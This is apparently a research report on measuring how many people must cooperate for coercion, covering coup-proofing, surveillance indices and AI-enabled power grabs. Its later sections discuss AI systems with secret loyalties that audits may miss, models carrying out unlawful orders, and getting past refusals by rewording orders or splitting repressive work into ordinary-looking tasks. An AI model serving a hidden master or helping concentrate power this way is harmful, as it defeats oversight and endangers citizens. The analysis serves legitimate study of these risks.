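The power values are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The commander with 49 per cent of the troops has no more power than the commander with 1 per cent, because each is useful only as a partner for the largest commander, who needs only one of them. The Herfindahl index for the same shares is 0.49, which would suggest two equal commanders and a third with almost no power.

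The result is sensitive to the threshold. If the plot needs 52 per cent of the troops, the smallest commander's power drops to zero and the other two have half each. A legislature's rules fix its threshold exactly, but nobody knows within ten percentage points what share of the troops a coup needs, and that share probably depends on which troops they are and where they are stationed.

The index also assumes that all six orders are equally likely, so it treats no commander as more likely to side with one colleague than another. Real commanders have relatives, patrons and enemies who affect whose side they take. If the commander with 1 per cent always follows the commander with 50, those two can act together and the commander with 49 has no power. If he always follows the commander with 49, there are two blocs of 50 per cent and neither can act without the other. The commander with 49 then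 has a veto, even though the weights are the same.

A further weakness matters more for coercion. The table compares the index with the two headcounts for four rules.

| Rule for ordering a strike | Smallest sufficient group | Smallest blocking group | Shapley-Shubik values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of twelve officials | 12 | 1 | 1/12 each |
| Any one of twelve officials | 1 | 12 | 1/12 each |
| Any three of five officers | 3 | 3 | 1/5 each |
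| Any three of five officers, or the administrator alone | 1 | 4 | Administrator 1/2, officers 1/10 each |

The index is identical in the first two rows because twelve people in the same position always get a twelfth each, yet the first rule, State B's, makes a wrongful strike far less likely than the second. In the last row, the administrator gets only one half because the officers can also strike without him, but that does not make the target any safer. The index helps show who matters most under a given rule, while the headcounts are better for judging how dangerous the rule is.

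### The coalition that keeps a ruler in office

In political science, selectorate theory explains how rulers behave using a related number, the number of supporters they need. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out the theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power.

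The theory predicts that rulers with larger coalitions spend more on public goods and less on private rewards. A ruler with 100 million dollars can give a million each to a coalition of a hundred generals and party bosses. In a coalition of a million people, each would get only a hundred dollars, so the ruler would do better to buy roads and clinics that all of them can use.

A larger selectorate makes members of the ruler's coalition more loyal. Suppose the ruler and a challenger each need a coalition of a hundred people, and the challenger could pick anyone in the selectorate. If the selectorate has a million members, someone in the present coalition has about a one in 10,000 chance of a place in the next one, and so has a strong reason to stick with the ruler. If it has two hundred members, the chance is one in two, and defecting is much less risky.

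Measuring the coalition is difficult because rulers don't disclose whose support they need. The original measure gives a country up to four points, based on whether the regime is civilian, how competitive and how open the selection of its chief executive is, and whether political participation is fully competitive. Dividing the total by four gives a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. This is an established variable in political science, but it doesn't count the people in the coalition. It can't distinguish a dictator who depends on twelve people from one who depends on twelve hundred, and a democracy scores 1 whether it has two million voters or two hundred million.

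Critics have objected that the score mostly measures democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the statistical method used to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy had biased the results. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since built a finer-grained indicator from expert ratings of political institutions, but it is still a proxy for coalition size.

The winning coalition is the group whose support keeps a leader in office. Its members do not necessarily have a say in each thing the leader does, so even a perfect count of them would not measure the smallest group sufficient for a particular action. A president who needs tens of millions of votes to win an election may be able to order a missile launch without a vote.

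### What happens when rulers divide their armed forces

The best evidence on whether extra people act as a restraint comes from coups, which require soldiers to join in or at least stand aside. Many rulers try to raise the number of soldiers a plotter must win over by setting up presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside the army's chain of command. Scholars call this counterbalancing, a form of coup-proofing.

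The usual measure is the effective number of military organisations, which is established in research on coups and adapted from a measure for counting political parties. It applies the effective-number formula to each organisation's share of the country's military personnel. It counts regular troops and active reserves in every organisation capable of ground combat, including paramilitary ones, as Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster explain in *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*. An army of 80,000 with two guard forces of 10,000 each scores about 1.5. Böhmelt and colleagues note that a high value need not reflect a fear of coups, because some countries divide their forces to let them specialise.

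Researchers disagree about what dividing the armed forces achieves, partly because of how they have summarised one another's work. Jonathan Powell's 2012 article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, covered the world from 1961 to 2000 and tested whether rulers can deter coups by placing obstacles such as counterbalancing in soldiers' way, or by keeping soldiers content with money and equipment. Its abstract reports that both strategies are effective deterrents. Jin's *Coup-proofing* (2024) describes Powell's results as more mixed. In Jin's account, Powell found that paramilitary forces made coups rarer and less successful, but that the effective number of ground-combat organisations had no significant effect on the frequency or success of coups. The two accounts are compatible if the abstract's conclusion about obstacles rests on the result for paramilitaries. In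 that case, the strength of the ruler's own force would matter more than the number of forces.

*The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) proposed a U-shaped relationship between how divided a military is and the risk of a coup. The risk falls as the military becomes more divided, until there are about two equally strong organisations, and may rise again beyond that point. Data for 1975 to 1999 supported this for coup attempts but not for whether the attempts succeeded. Jin wrongly describes the risk as increasing up to the turning point and then increasing "once again". According to the original abstract, the risk falls first.

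One plausible reason for the U-shape is that loyal soldiers need to coordinate as much as plotters do. Before Idi Amin's coup in Uganda in 1971, President Milton Obote had divided his security forces so thoroughly that they failed to unite in his defence, although most of the army did not back Amin. In Kenya in 1982, by contrast, a strong government paramilitary force, the General Service Unit, helped crush a revolt by members of the air force.

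The turning point is also harder to apply than it sounds, because the same effective number can describe different balances of force. With two equal forces, the effective number is 2, and a rebel force would face an opponent of its own size. The effective number is also 2 when an army has two-thirds of the troops and two guard forces have a sixth each, but that army outnumbers both guards combined by two to one.

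Using new data on security forces around the world and sixteen case studies, De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with other security forces, but attempts were no rarer. According to a summary by Hamilton College, where De Bruin was then an assistant professor, creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. The likely reason is that officers resent the new rival, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), a blog interview about De Bruin's later book. Also according to the interview, a coup attempt is more likely to grow into a civil war when several armed forces exist.

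De Bruin found that extra forces lower a plot's chance of success mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making the plot harder to organise because more people must be recruited. This matters for counting people because a second force that would stand aside adds to the effective number of organisations but gives the ruler little protection.

Other researchers are less convinced that counterbalancing works. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) started from about a hundred causes of coups proposed in earlier studies, which had reached no consensus. In a review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann writes that this research left him doubtful that counterbalancing prevents coups, and that he would like to see whether the result for coup success holds with different indicators. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa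 from 1950 to 2013, found that coups became less frequent but the risk of eventually falling to one persisted. The right strategy may also depend on who is plotting. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) point out that senior officers and lower-ranking combat officers have different incentives and opportunities, so an obstacle to one group may not hinder the other.

In all these studies, cause and effect are hard to separate. Rulers who fear a coup have the most reason to divide their forces, which could make counterbalancing look useless even if it helps. But rulers who feel secure may be the only ones who dare to do it, which would make it look better than it is. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) addresses this second possibility by examining how dictators manage to split their forces when the army might retaliate, and treats the timing as essential. The evidence that counterbalancing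 makes coups fail is fairly good, partly because De Bruin's case studies agree with the statistics, but the evidence that it discourages attempts is weak.

Dividing the armed forces to prevent coups also makes them less effective. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, argue that coup-proofing damages soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder to coordinate units, so the more coup-proofed side fights worse. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, adds that rival forces take resources from the regular army. An index of military personnel or spending would not measure this loss of effectiveness.

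### Jin's estimate for 76 countries

Jin treats coup-proofing as a latent variable, one that can't be observed directly, and estimates it from sixteen yes-or-no indicators that each capture only part of it. The estimates cover 76 countries between 1965 and 2005, or 2,947 country-years. Eight indicators concern security forces, such as whether the country has a presidential guard or an armed unit near the capital outside the army's chain of command. Six record whether civilians or serving officers hold various cabinet posts. The last two record purges of officers and cuts in military spending.

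The method comes from educational testing, where it estimates a pupil's ability from right and wrong answers. If θ is a country's level of coup-proofing in a given year, the probability of observing an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ + b)])

Here b is the item's easiness, or how readily it appears even at low levels of coup-proofing, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates low levels from high ones. For example, using invented values, an item with b = −1 and a = 2 has a 12 per cent chance of appearing when θ is 0 and an 88 per cent chance when θ is 2. With a = 0.5, the chances are 38 and 62 per cent, so observing the item gives much less information about θ. The model estimates a and b from the data along with θ, so the researcher does not have to choose the items' weights.

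The results are sensible. Militarised police appear even in countries with little coup-proofing, while a presidential guard or secret police usually indicates more of it. Armed counterweights near the capital and units that report to the regime separately from the army appear only where coup-proofing is very high. Of the security-force items, these two best distinguish countries with more coup-proofing from those with less. Civilians run the foreign and justice ministries more often than the interior and defence ministries, which control armed men.

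The method improves on a simple tally by attaching a margin of uncertainty to each estimate. But Jin requires every item to count in the same direction, and a second presidential guard adds nothing to the estimate. The model therefore can't represent Böhmelt and Pilster's turning point, beyond which more division may do harm. Jin also leaves out long-standing democracies, on the grounds that they face little risk of a coup, so the scale can't be used to compare them with dictatorships.

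### Formal division and the willingness to refuse

Coup-proofing scores measure only how hard a ruler is to overthrow, and a ruler who scores highly may still find it easy to misuse force. Jin counts a civilian defence minister as a sign of coup-proofing, and notes that rulers often fill such posts with relatives and loyalists. Appointing a relative makes a coup harder but does little to restrain the ruler.

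Counterbalancing can even weaken the restraint on a ruler. Suppose a president wants troops to fire on protesters. If there is a single army, its commander can stop this by refusing. If the president controls five separate forces and any one of them could do the job, all five commanders must refuse. The smallest group that can block the order has grown from one person to five, even though force looks more dispersed when measured by the effective number of military organisations. Coup statistics can't show how often this happens, because they record only attempts against the ruler.

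One proposal for handling this dependence is to count everyone who could not realistically refuse the same superior as one decision-maker. In the example of the five officers, without the administrator, if the defence minister can dismiss two of them on the spot and they will do as told, a strike needs the minister and one independent officer. The smallest sufficient group is then two decision-makers instead of three. If the minister controls three of the five in this way, it is one, even though the law on strikes is the same in every case.

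The evidence for which bloc an official belongs to is mostly who appoints and pays them, what happened to the last person who refused, and whether they have any independent information about the order. Past refusals are the most direct evidence, but they are rare and hard to interpret. If nobody in a country has refused for thirty years, the generals may be very obedient, or the ruler may have expected them to refuse and never given the order.

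## Whether AI reduces the need for human cooperation

A soldier's or official's willingness to refuse matters only while the ruler needs that person to carry out the order. Several researchers argue that AI will remove this need, so that the smallest sufficient group for many coercive actions shrinks, perhaps to one. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the case at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The argument has five premises:

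1. Coercion has needed many helpers.
2. The helpers' ability to refuse has restrained rulers.
3. AI can do the helpers' work.
4. AI will obey whoever directs it in cases where people would refuse.
5. The people who build and maintain the AI do not inherit the power to refuse.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. For example, if AI can't do the work, rulers still need their police, and if the engineers can refuse, rulers depend on engineers instead. An outsider could in principle observe something that bears on each premise, though all the indicators below are proposed rather than established measures.

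### Coercion has needed many helpers

Armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. Forethought argues that this dependence on people spreads power through society even under a dictator. If machines took over these roles, someone seeking power would no longer have to win over soldiers, bureaucrats, judges and intelligence officers. *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, published in 2026 by the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, calls this "coalition substitution".

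The historical premise is hard to dispute, but some coups have needed few active helpers. Forethought itself notes that a few battalions have been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Even then, the rest of the army had to stand aside, and governing a country takes far more people than seizing its capital.

It makes sense to count the people involved in one defined action, from the order to the result. If a police force once needed forty people to trace and arrest a suspect and now needs six, that task depends on the cooperation of fewer people. The total size of the force is a poorer guide because it also changes with budgets and outsourcing.

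### Helpers who might refuse have restrained rulers

The political scientist Steven Feldstein told the Human Rights Foundation in an interview that from the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power in coups by members of their own regime. A single insider can also cause trouble for a regime. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, ran onto the set of the evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe the propaganda.

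The people a regime relies on often obey its orders. In January 2026, Iranians joined the country's largest protests since 1979, and the regime found enough people willing to shoot at them. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) reports that the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and that the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand.

The possibility of disloyalty has restrained rulers even when nobody refused orders, because guarding against it made their governments less capable. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. A general who is good at winning wars is also well placed to lead a coup, so dictators tend to appoint people who are loyal and mediocre, whom Hannah Arendt called "crackpots and fools". Their governments then make poor decisions and cope badly with crises.

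Coup-proofing measures, such as purges and rival security forces, are easier to observe than refusals to cooperate. If a ruler dropped these measures when machines took over the helpers' work, that would suggest that the helpers had lost their leverage, although the ruler might also relax for unrelated reasons, such as a weak opposition.

### AI can do the helpers' work

*The AI Autocrat* (Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) argues that AI offers autocrats two ways out of the trade-off between loyal and competent subordinates. The ruler can keep capable subordinates and watch them closely enough to deter disloyalty (monitoring), or replace them with machines (substitution). Gunitsky develops the distinction in a related academic paper, which treats both as ways of aligning subordinates' behaviour with the ruler's wishes. Monitoring makes subordinates less free to refuse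 without reducing their number, so a headcount would not detect the change.

China's Zero Trust system monitored officials by comparing records across more than 150 government databases, and it flagged 8,700 of them for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. The system seems to have failed because it exposed people whose cooperation the state still needed. This is one case, and it concerned corruption rather than disobedience. Still, software that detects unexplained changes in an official's spending or meetings could presumably also help to uncover a plot.

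AI has replaced people most in work that consists of producing or sorting information. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, said in 2024 that a growing number of its presenters were AI-generated. These presenters can't protest on air. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee says that biometric software lets investigators quickly process terabytes of video and identify hundreds of suspects.

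Governments plan to use AI much more widely. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2026 that AI agents would run half of federal government operations within two years. The US federal government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in April 2026. Nathan Sanders and Schneier report that this was 70 per cent more than in the last year of the Biden administration. These figures are weak evidence that AI reduces the need for human cooperation. Plans may fail, and the American list includes uses in public health and nuclear reactor safety, so its length doesn't show how much coercion AI can carry out.

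Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026), in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that AI surveillance still depends on people to make arrests, and that these enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran installed AI cameras to detect women breaking the dress code, but women continued to break it. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that requiring people to check every alert brings back the delays AI was supposed to remove, while letting the system act alone magnifies the consequences of its errors. Feldstein's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) argues that AI also helps a regime's opponents, since activists can use it to organise and to expose corruption.

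One reply is that some coercion requires very little enforcement on the street. During a banking scandal in China's Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly stopped depositors from travelling to a protest by turning their Covid health codes red. The officials did this by changing database entries, so they did not have to send police after each depositor.

Forethought replies that its argument concerns much more advanced AI, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. The failure of Iran's cameras is not evidence against that argument, but today's systems don't confirm it either. The premise that AI reduces the need for human cooperation currently looks true for watching and sorting, partly true for administration, and mostly unproven for holding a street against a crowd.

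The natural indicator is the share of enforcement tasks that a system completes without a human decision. Each kind of task needs a separate figure. A police force that issues 10,000 automated speeding fines and sends officers on ten raids would score 99.9 per cent on a combined measure, but the raids, which still need officers, probably matter more to the government's political opponents.

A human decision may also be a formality. An officer who has to review 600 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* describes a study with a category for such formalities, "symbolic safeguards", meaning accountability processes without genuine enforcement. An inspector could test the officer by planting some plainly wrong alerts and counting how many the officer approves.

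### AI will obey where people would refuse

Forethought expects pressure for AI systems to follow the law, especially in armies and governments, and doesn't assume they will obey leaders by default. But it worries that leaders will push back against this pressure and often win. In one of its scenarios, a military under threat from a rival rushes to buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for what to do when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out some illegal orders, even if nobody was planning a coup when the military bought them.

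The report identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

A system with singular loyalty serves one person or a small group above the law and every other allegiance. In Longview Philanthropy's definition, it respects legal and moral limits only when doing so is useful to that person or group. The loyalty may be open, as when a popular president demands that the government's AI put presidential directives first.

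An AI system has a secret loyalty when the people who use and oversee it don't know whom it serves. Any count of its controllers based on visible evidence will then be wrong. Suppose that in State B, the hypothetical country where twelve officials must all agree to a missile launch, an AI system now carries out the officials' orders but secretly answers to one outsider. A count based on the law, the officials' own accounts and every past drill would put the smallest sufficient group at twelve people, although the outsider alone is enough.

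Interviewing more officials wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty in an AI system. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most likely source of such loyalties. The evidence would have to come from examining the system itself, and Forethought warns that an audit could miss a secret loyalty, especially if the developer is far ahead of the auditors technically. Anyone who reports how many people control an AI-run weapon or police system should therefore also report who audited the system and how thoroughly.

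Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. A handful of organisations already do most frontier development, and some release certain models only to selected users. Executives or officials could cite security or productivity to narrow access further. Both kinds of AI loyalty become dangerous once armies and ministries have adopted AI, but exclusive access can be dangerous earlier, because a small group could use advanced systems for strategy, weapons design or hacking while the rest of the state still depended on people. Exclusive access could also make both loyalty problems worse by giving that group better ways to create loyal systems and hide what it had done.

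Even AI that sometimes refuses orders checks power differently from a human workforce. Suppose a crackdown needs at least 800 of a garrison's 1,000 soldiers, and each soldier independently has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. About 700 will obey, so the crackdown will almost certainly fail. Now suppose the garrison is 1,000 robots running one model that refuses 30 per cent of such orders, and all the copies make the same decision. The crackdown then goes ahead 70 per cent of the time. If the commander can reword the order, and each version independently has a 70 per cent chance of success, three attempts raise the figure to 97 per cent.

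Real soldiers watch one another and don't decide independently, so the difference between soldiers and copies of one model is smaller than the example suggests. Identical copies would be an advantage if the model refused every unlawful order, because no copy would be easier to persuade than the others. Until somebody can show that a model is that reliable, the example supports Forethought's advice that governments buy military AI from several providers and that no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

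### What developers promise and what models refuse

Some developers want their models to act as a check. *PowerBench* cites 2026 policies in which Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately and OpenAI says its models should not erode civic participation. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic makes an argument similar to the second premise, that power grabs have needed many people's cooperation and AI could remove that check. Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with such power grabs, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic itself. However, the constitution applies to general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it.

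In March 2026, Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 requests to help with projects such as mass surveillance or the persecution of critics. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. Hall then asked the models to do routine programming work on software whose code clearly showed an authoritarian purpose, such as fixing a bug in a social credit database. All five complied almost every time.

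The programming result matters more for the fourth premise than the results for direct requests, because a government that wanted a repressive system would probably divide the work into ordinary-looking tasks. People also miss the purpose of their work, but a clerk may eventually learn it from colleagues or the news. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested, so the individual scores are out of date.

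*PowerBench* covers 24 models and less extreme requests, none of which specify a method. On average, the models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent of requests to make someone else lose power, and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. In that last group, the refusal rate rose from 13.8 per cent when the power would be taken from an individual to 41.3 per cent when it would be taken from a whole society.

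The models therefore distinguish between kinds of request roughly as one would hope, but they gave at least some help with most requests to take power from a society. A request should also get more scrutiny when it comes from a ruler than when it comes from a newcomer, but *PowerBench* found that the user's existing power had no detectable effect within any one type of request, and only a modest effect when it pooled the types.

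An operator's standing instructions to a model, known as the system prompt, can also change its behaviour. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) found that a simple authoritarian system prompt made 15 of 17 models promote more authoritarian attitudes. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on material from real influence campaigns by authoritarian states, and most helped at least some of the time.

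A model's refusals can also serve rulers. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests set in different countries. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They also refused more often to help people mobilise than to help them express opinions, even when the mobilisation was peaceful and supported the government. A crude count of political refusals would therefore give a high score to a model that won't help citizens organise. The strictest models were also not the hardest to get around.

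People also disagree about whether models should refuse government requests. Early in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew red lines around mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called this an attempt to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Hall sees some merit in both positions. Models that help with anything can become tools of repression. But an elected government has a claim, which a private company lacks, to decide what is legitimate, and a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could be ordinary administration.

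A compromise is to have models refuse only unlawful orders. Longview Philanthropy lists unsolved problems with this, such as what a model should do when an order looks valid but the model predicts a court would strike it down. Soldiers face the same question, but every copy of a model may make the same mistake.

It is still worth testing whether a system refuses unlawful orders, provided the testers use the version that the police or army has deployed, with its real instructions, and include orders split into harmless-looking parts. Results from a public chatbot don't carry over to the deployed version. Hall points out that such tests can't show what someone with special access inside a government or laboratory could get a model to do. A refusal score therefore means little without knowing who can change the system.

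### The engineers do not inherit the power to refuse

Gunitsky and Schneier most directly dispute the premise that AI reduces a ruler's need for human cooperation. They argue that AI systems need people to build, maintain and retrain them, and that a dictator can't judge such technical work. A ruler who automates to escape dependence on unreliable people therefore comes to depend on a smaller and less transparent group of engineers. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them.

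The engineers could delay an alert by a few hours, or make a recognition system fail when it would help a challenger, perhaps without anyone in the palace noticing. Niu (2026) uses the history of imperial China to make a similar argument about governments in general. A ruler can keep formal authority while the actual ability to govern moves to the intermediaries between the ruler and events.

Russia has acted as if its IT specialists are hard to replace. When they began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. But any economy needs programmers, so these measures don't show that the Kremlin feared sabotage of its surveillance.

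A defender of the premise could reply that a small group is cheaper to buy off, as selectorate theory implies, and easier to watch. They could add that the engineers' leverage may do little for the public. When the Praetorian Guard abandoned Nero for a rival, it restrained Nero but hardly protected ordinary Romans. Engineers who never face a crowd may also be less likely than conscripts to refuse to act against it.

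AI may eventually do the engineers' work as well. Forethought's scenarios include an AI project that replaces its senior engineers, while Gunitsky expects AI systems to need human staff for the foreseeable future. The two sides probably disagree most about this, and the disagreement is more about future technology than politics. If Gunitsky is right, automation will shrink the group of people who can refuse to cooperate and change who belongs to it. If AI can also maintain and retrain itself reliably while staying loyal, few people may be left in that group.

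Many autocracies will have to rent frontier AI from abroad, which shifts the power to refuse cooperation to another country. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi, so the Emirates' automated government could depend partly on companies under American law. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month. Gunitsky compares such suppliers to the foreign guards that Byzantine emperors employed because outsiders had no local faction to support. Renting may reduce the risk of a palace coup, but it gives a foreign government a way to disable the system.

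The number of people who can change a system's instructions is a useful indicator, but it is easy to misread because it doesn't show how many of them must cooperate to make a change. If thirty engineers can each change a police system alone, one of them is enough to redirect it. An assessment should include both numbers, along with the number of people who can switch the system off.

The engineers' power also depends on how long the system would keep working if they all walked out. A soldier's refusal to fire takes effect immediately. If arrests would stop within an hour of a walkout, the engineers have close to the same power as the soldier, but if the system would run for another year, the ruler has a year to replace them.

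## Measuring control over surveillance

A government that wants to punish people for attending a protest must do four jobs, each of which depends on different people. It must collect data, such as video of the crowd and a list of the phones nearby. It must link the data to other records, so that a face or phone number leads to a name and address. It must analyse the result, for example to tell organisers from passers-by. Then someone must act on the analysis, by arresting people, stopping their salaries or cancelling their passports.

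AI makes linking and analysis much cheaper. Software can match a face to an identity photograph, or recognise that "Mohammed" in a tax file and "Muhammad" in a hospital file are the same man, and a language model can summarise a year of someone's messages in minutes. Longview Philanthropy argues that governments and businesses already collect data faster than they can analyse it, so near-ubiquitous surveillance may be possible in advanced economies without new hardware, especially if end-to-end encryption disappears. Longview gives no cost figures, but the argument is plausible because software can analyse footage that nobody had time to watch. AI saves less on collection and action. Cameras still need poles, power and repairs, and most arrests still need police officers, although the officials in Henan restricted depositors' movements without police by turning their health codes red.

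A count of cameras measures only the collection of footage. Feldstein (2022) reports in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that Pakistan's government installed 8,000 cameras in Lahore in 2016, but that total crime in the surrounding province, Punjab, rose or stayed flat over the next several years. Feldstein suggests that such projects disappoint because governments lack expertise or buy systems that can't exchange data. Provincial crime figures are a rough test of one city's cameras, and they don't show whether the police could have used the cameras to follow a politician. A camera count can also understate surveillance power. If a city buys software that searches all its old footage by face, its power to watch people rises sharply without any new cameras.

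### What existing indices record

Steven Feldstein first published his AI Global Surveillance Index in 2019. In the newest edition, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, Feldstein (2022) found evidence that at least 97 of 179 governments were using AI for public surveillance. Public facial recognition was the most common type, found in 78 countries, followed by smart policing (data-driven tools for tasks such as predicting crime) in 69, smart-city platforms in 64 and social media monitoring in 38.

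These totals show where a technology is present, so a country with one trial in one city adds as much as a country with cameras on every street. The index leaves out private premises and automated border control, and none of its four categories covers spyware for breaking into phones. Because Feldstein relied on public documents, a country with a lively press may look more heavily surveilled than a secretive one. IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, criticised the first edition in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* for how it compared China with Western democracies and for basic errors in its lists of key suppliers. Feldstein revised some of it in response. The data stop in March 2022, before language models that can read intercepted messages became widely available.

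The political science database V-Dem includes digital indicators from a partner survey, described in the Digital Society Project's *DSP Codebook v8* (2026). Experts on each country answer multiple-choice questions for every year from 2000 to 2025, and a statistical model from the same family as Jin's coup-proofing model converts their answers to a common scale. One question asks how comprehensively the government monitors political content on social media, from virtually all of it (0) to almost none (4). Others ask what personal data the law lets the government see, and whether the state monitors and regulates online content itself or leaves this to private companies.

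The Digital Society Project's survey asks experts separately whether a government could block websites or shut down the internet and whether it does. For surveillance, it asks only about practice, so a government that could read everything but chose not to would get a good score. Experts skip the question about legal access to data for countries with no privacy law, so the worldwide average for that question could improve when a country with a weak law repeals it and is no longer counted. The project also strongly advises against using any score based on three or fewer experts.

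*Freedom on the Net*, an annual survey by the American organisation Freedom House, scores countries out of 100 using the 21 questions in its *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology*. State surveillance accounts for six points, data collection by companies for six, and limits on anonymity and encryption for four. A country could score zero on all three, get full marks elsewhere and finish with 84, well above the 70 needed for the label "Free". The 2026 edition, *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), reports extensive federal surveillance of American activists who were organising against immigration agents in Minnesota, but the United States is still "Free", with an unchanged score of 73. This edition covers 38 countries, after Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 others, so its averages aren't comparable with last year's.

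Freedom House asks whether the authorities have the technical capacity to intercept private messages, which comes closer to measuring capability than anything in the other two indices. But this is one of nine prompts behind a six-point score, so readers can't recover the answer from the published score. All three indices are established ways of describing adoption, practice or rights, but none records how many people inside a government can run a search.

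### Spread across countries and control within them

Of the 97 governments in Feldstein's index, 52 were democracies, so surveillance AI is widely dispersed among states. Control within each state is a separate matter, because exporting the technology can spread it internationally while concentrating power inside the country that buys it.

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on the global trade in surveillance AI and found that China exports substantially more of it than other countries do, with a larger lead than in other frontier technologies. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI and more likely to get it from China, especially after domestic unrest. An earlier version of the paper reported no such bias towards autocracies in AI imports from the United States or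 in imports of other frontier technologies from China. This makes it harder to explain the pattern as autocracies simply trading more with China.

The imports also coincide with broader declines in the buyers' institutions. This doesn't show that the technology caused the declines, because a ruler who has decided to crush the opposition has reason both to buy cameras and to weaken the courts. Either way, the buyer's police gain a new tool when fewer people can restrain them.

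Chinese companies dominate the hardware. Feldstein cites an estimate that Hikvision and Dahua had nearly 40 per cent of the world market for surveillance cameras, and counts more than eighty countries that use Chinese surveillance technology. European, American and Japanese companies also sell to authoritarian governments. Even a manufacturer with a large share of camera sales has less leverage than a company that hosts the analysis of the footage, because an installed camera can keep working for years without its maker's help.

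Commercial spyware lets a government with no skilled hackers of its own read a chosen person's phone. If the seller runs the servers, it can cut the customer off, and it may learn whom the customer is watching. More competition among spyware sellers would spread this capability to more governments and weaken each seller's power to withhold it, but it would not increase the number of officials who must agree before an agency breaks into a journalist's phone.

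### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The most careful evidence on what surveillance AI does inside a country comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used a world news database to collect 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost three million government purchasing contracts for those awarded to any of 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found 28,023 from public security agencies such as the police.

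The first test was whether unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, led its police to buy more facial recognition in the next quarter. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with an increase of about 0.20 standard deviations in procurement. That means about 18 more events of unrest, against a quarterly average of 2.4, went with roughly 0.7 more contracts, against an average of 1.7.

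Places with a lot of unrest may differ from others in ways that also affect police spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the unrest that local weather could predict, reasoning that a thunderstorm can keep a crowd at home but does not directly affect police budgets. An algorithm chose the best predictors from 18 weather variables and their combinations with unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was larger, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 random splits was 0.24, so the larger figures are probably too high.

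Testing whether facial recognition reduces unrest was harder, because police buy the most where they expect trouble, which makes a simple comparison of prefectures misleading. The study looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely, and found that such weather had less effect in prefectures whose police already had more AI. AI bought by banks, hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security made no such difference, which suggests that the police systems mattered, rather than some general feature of technologically advanced places.

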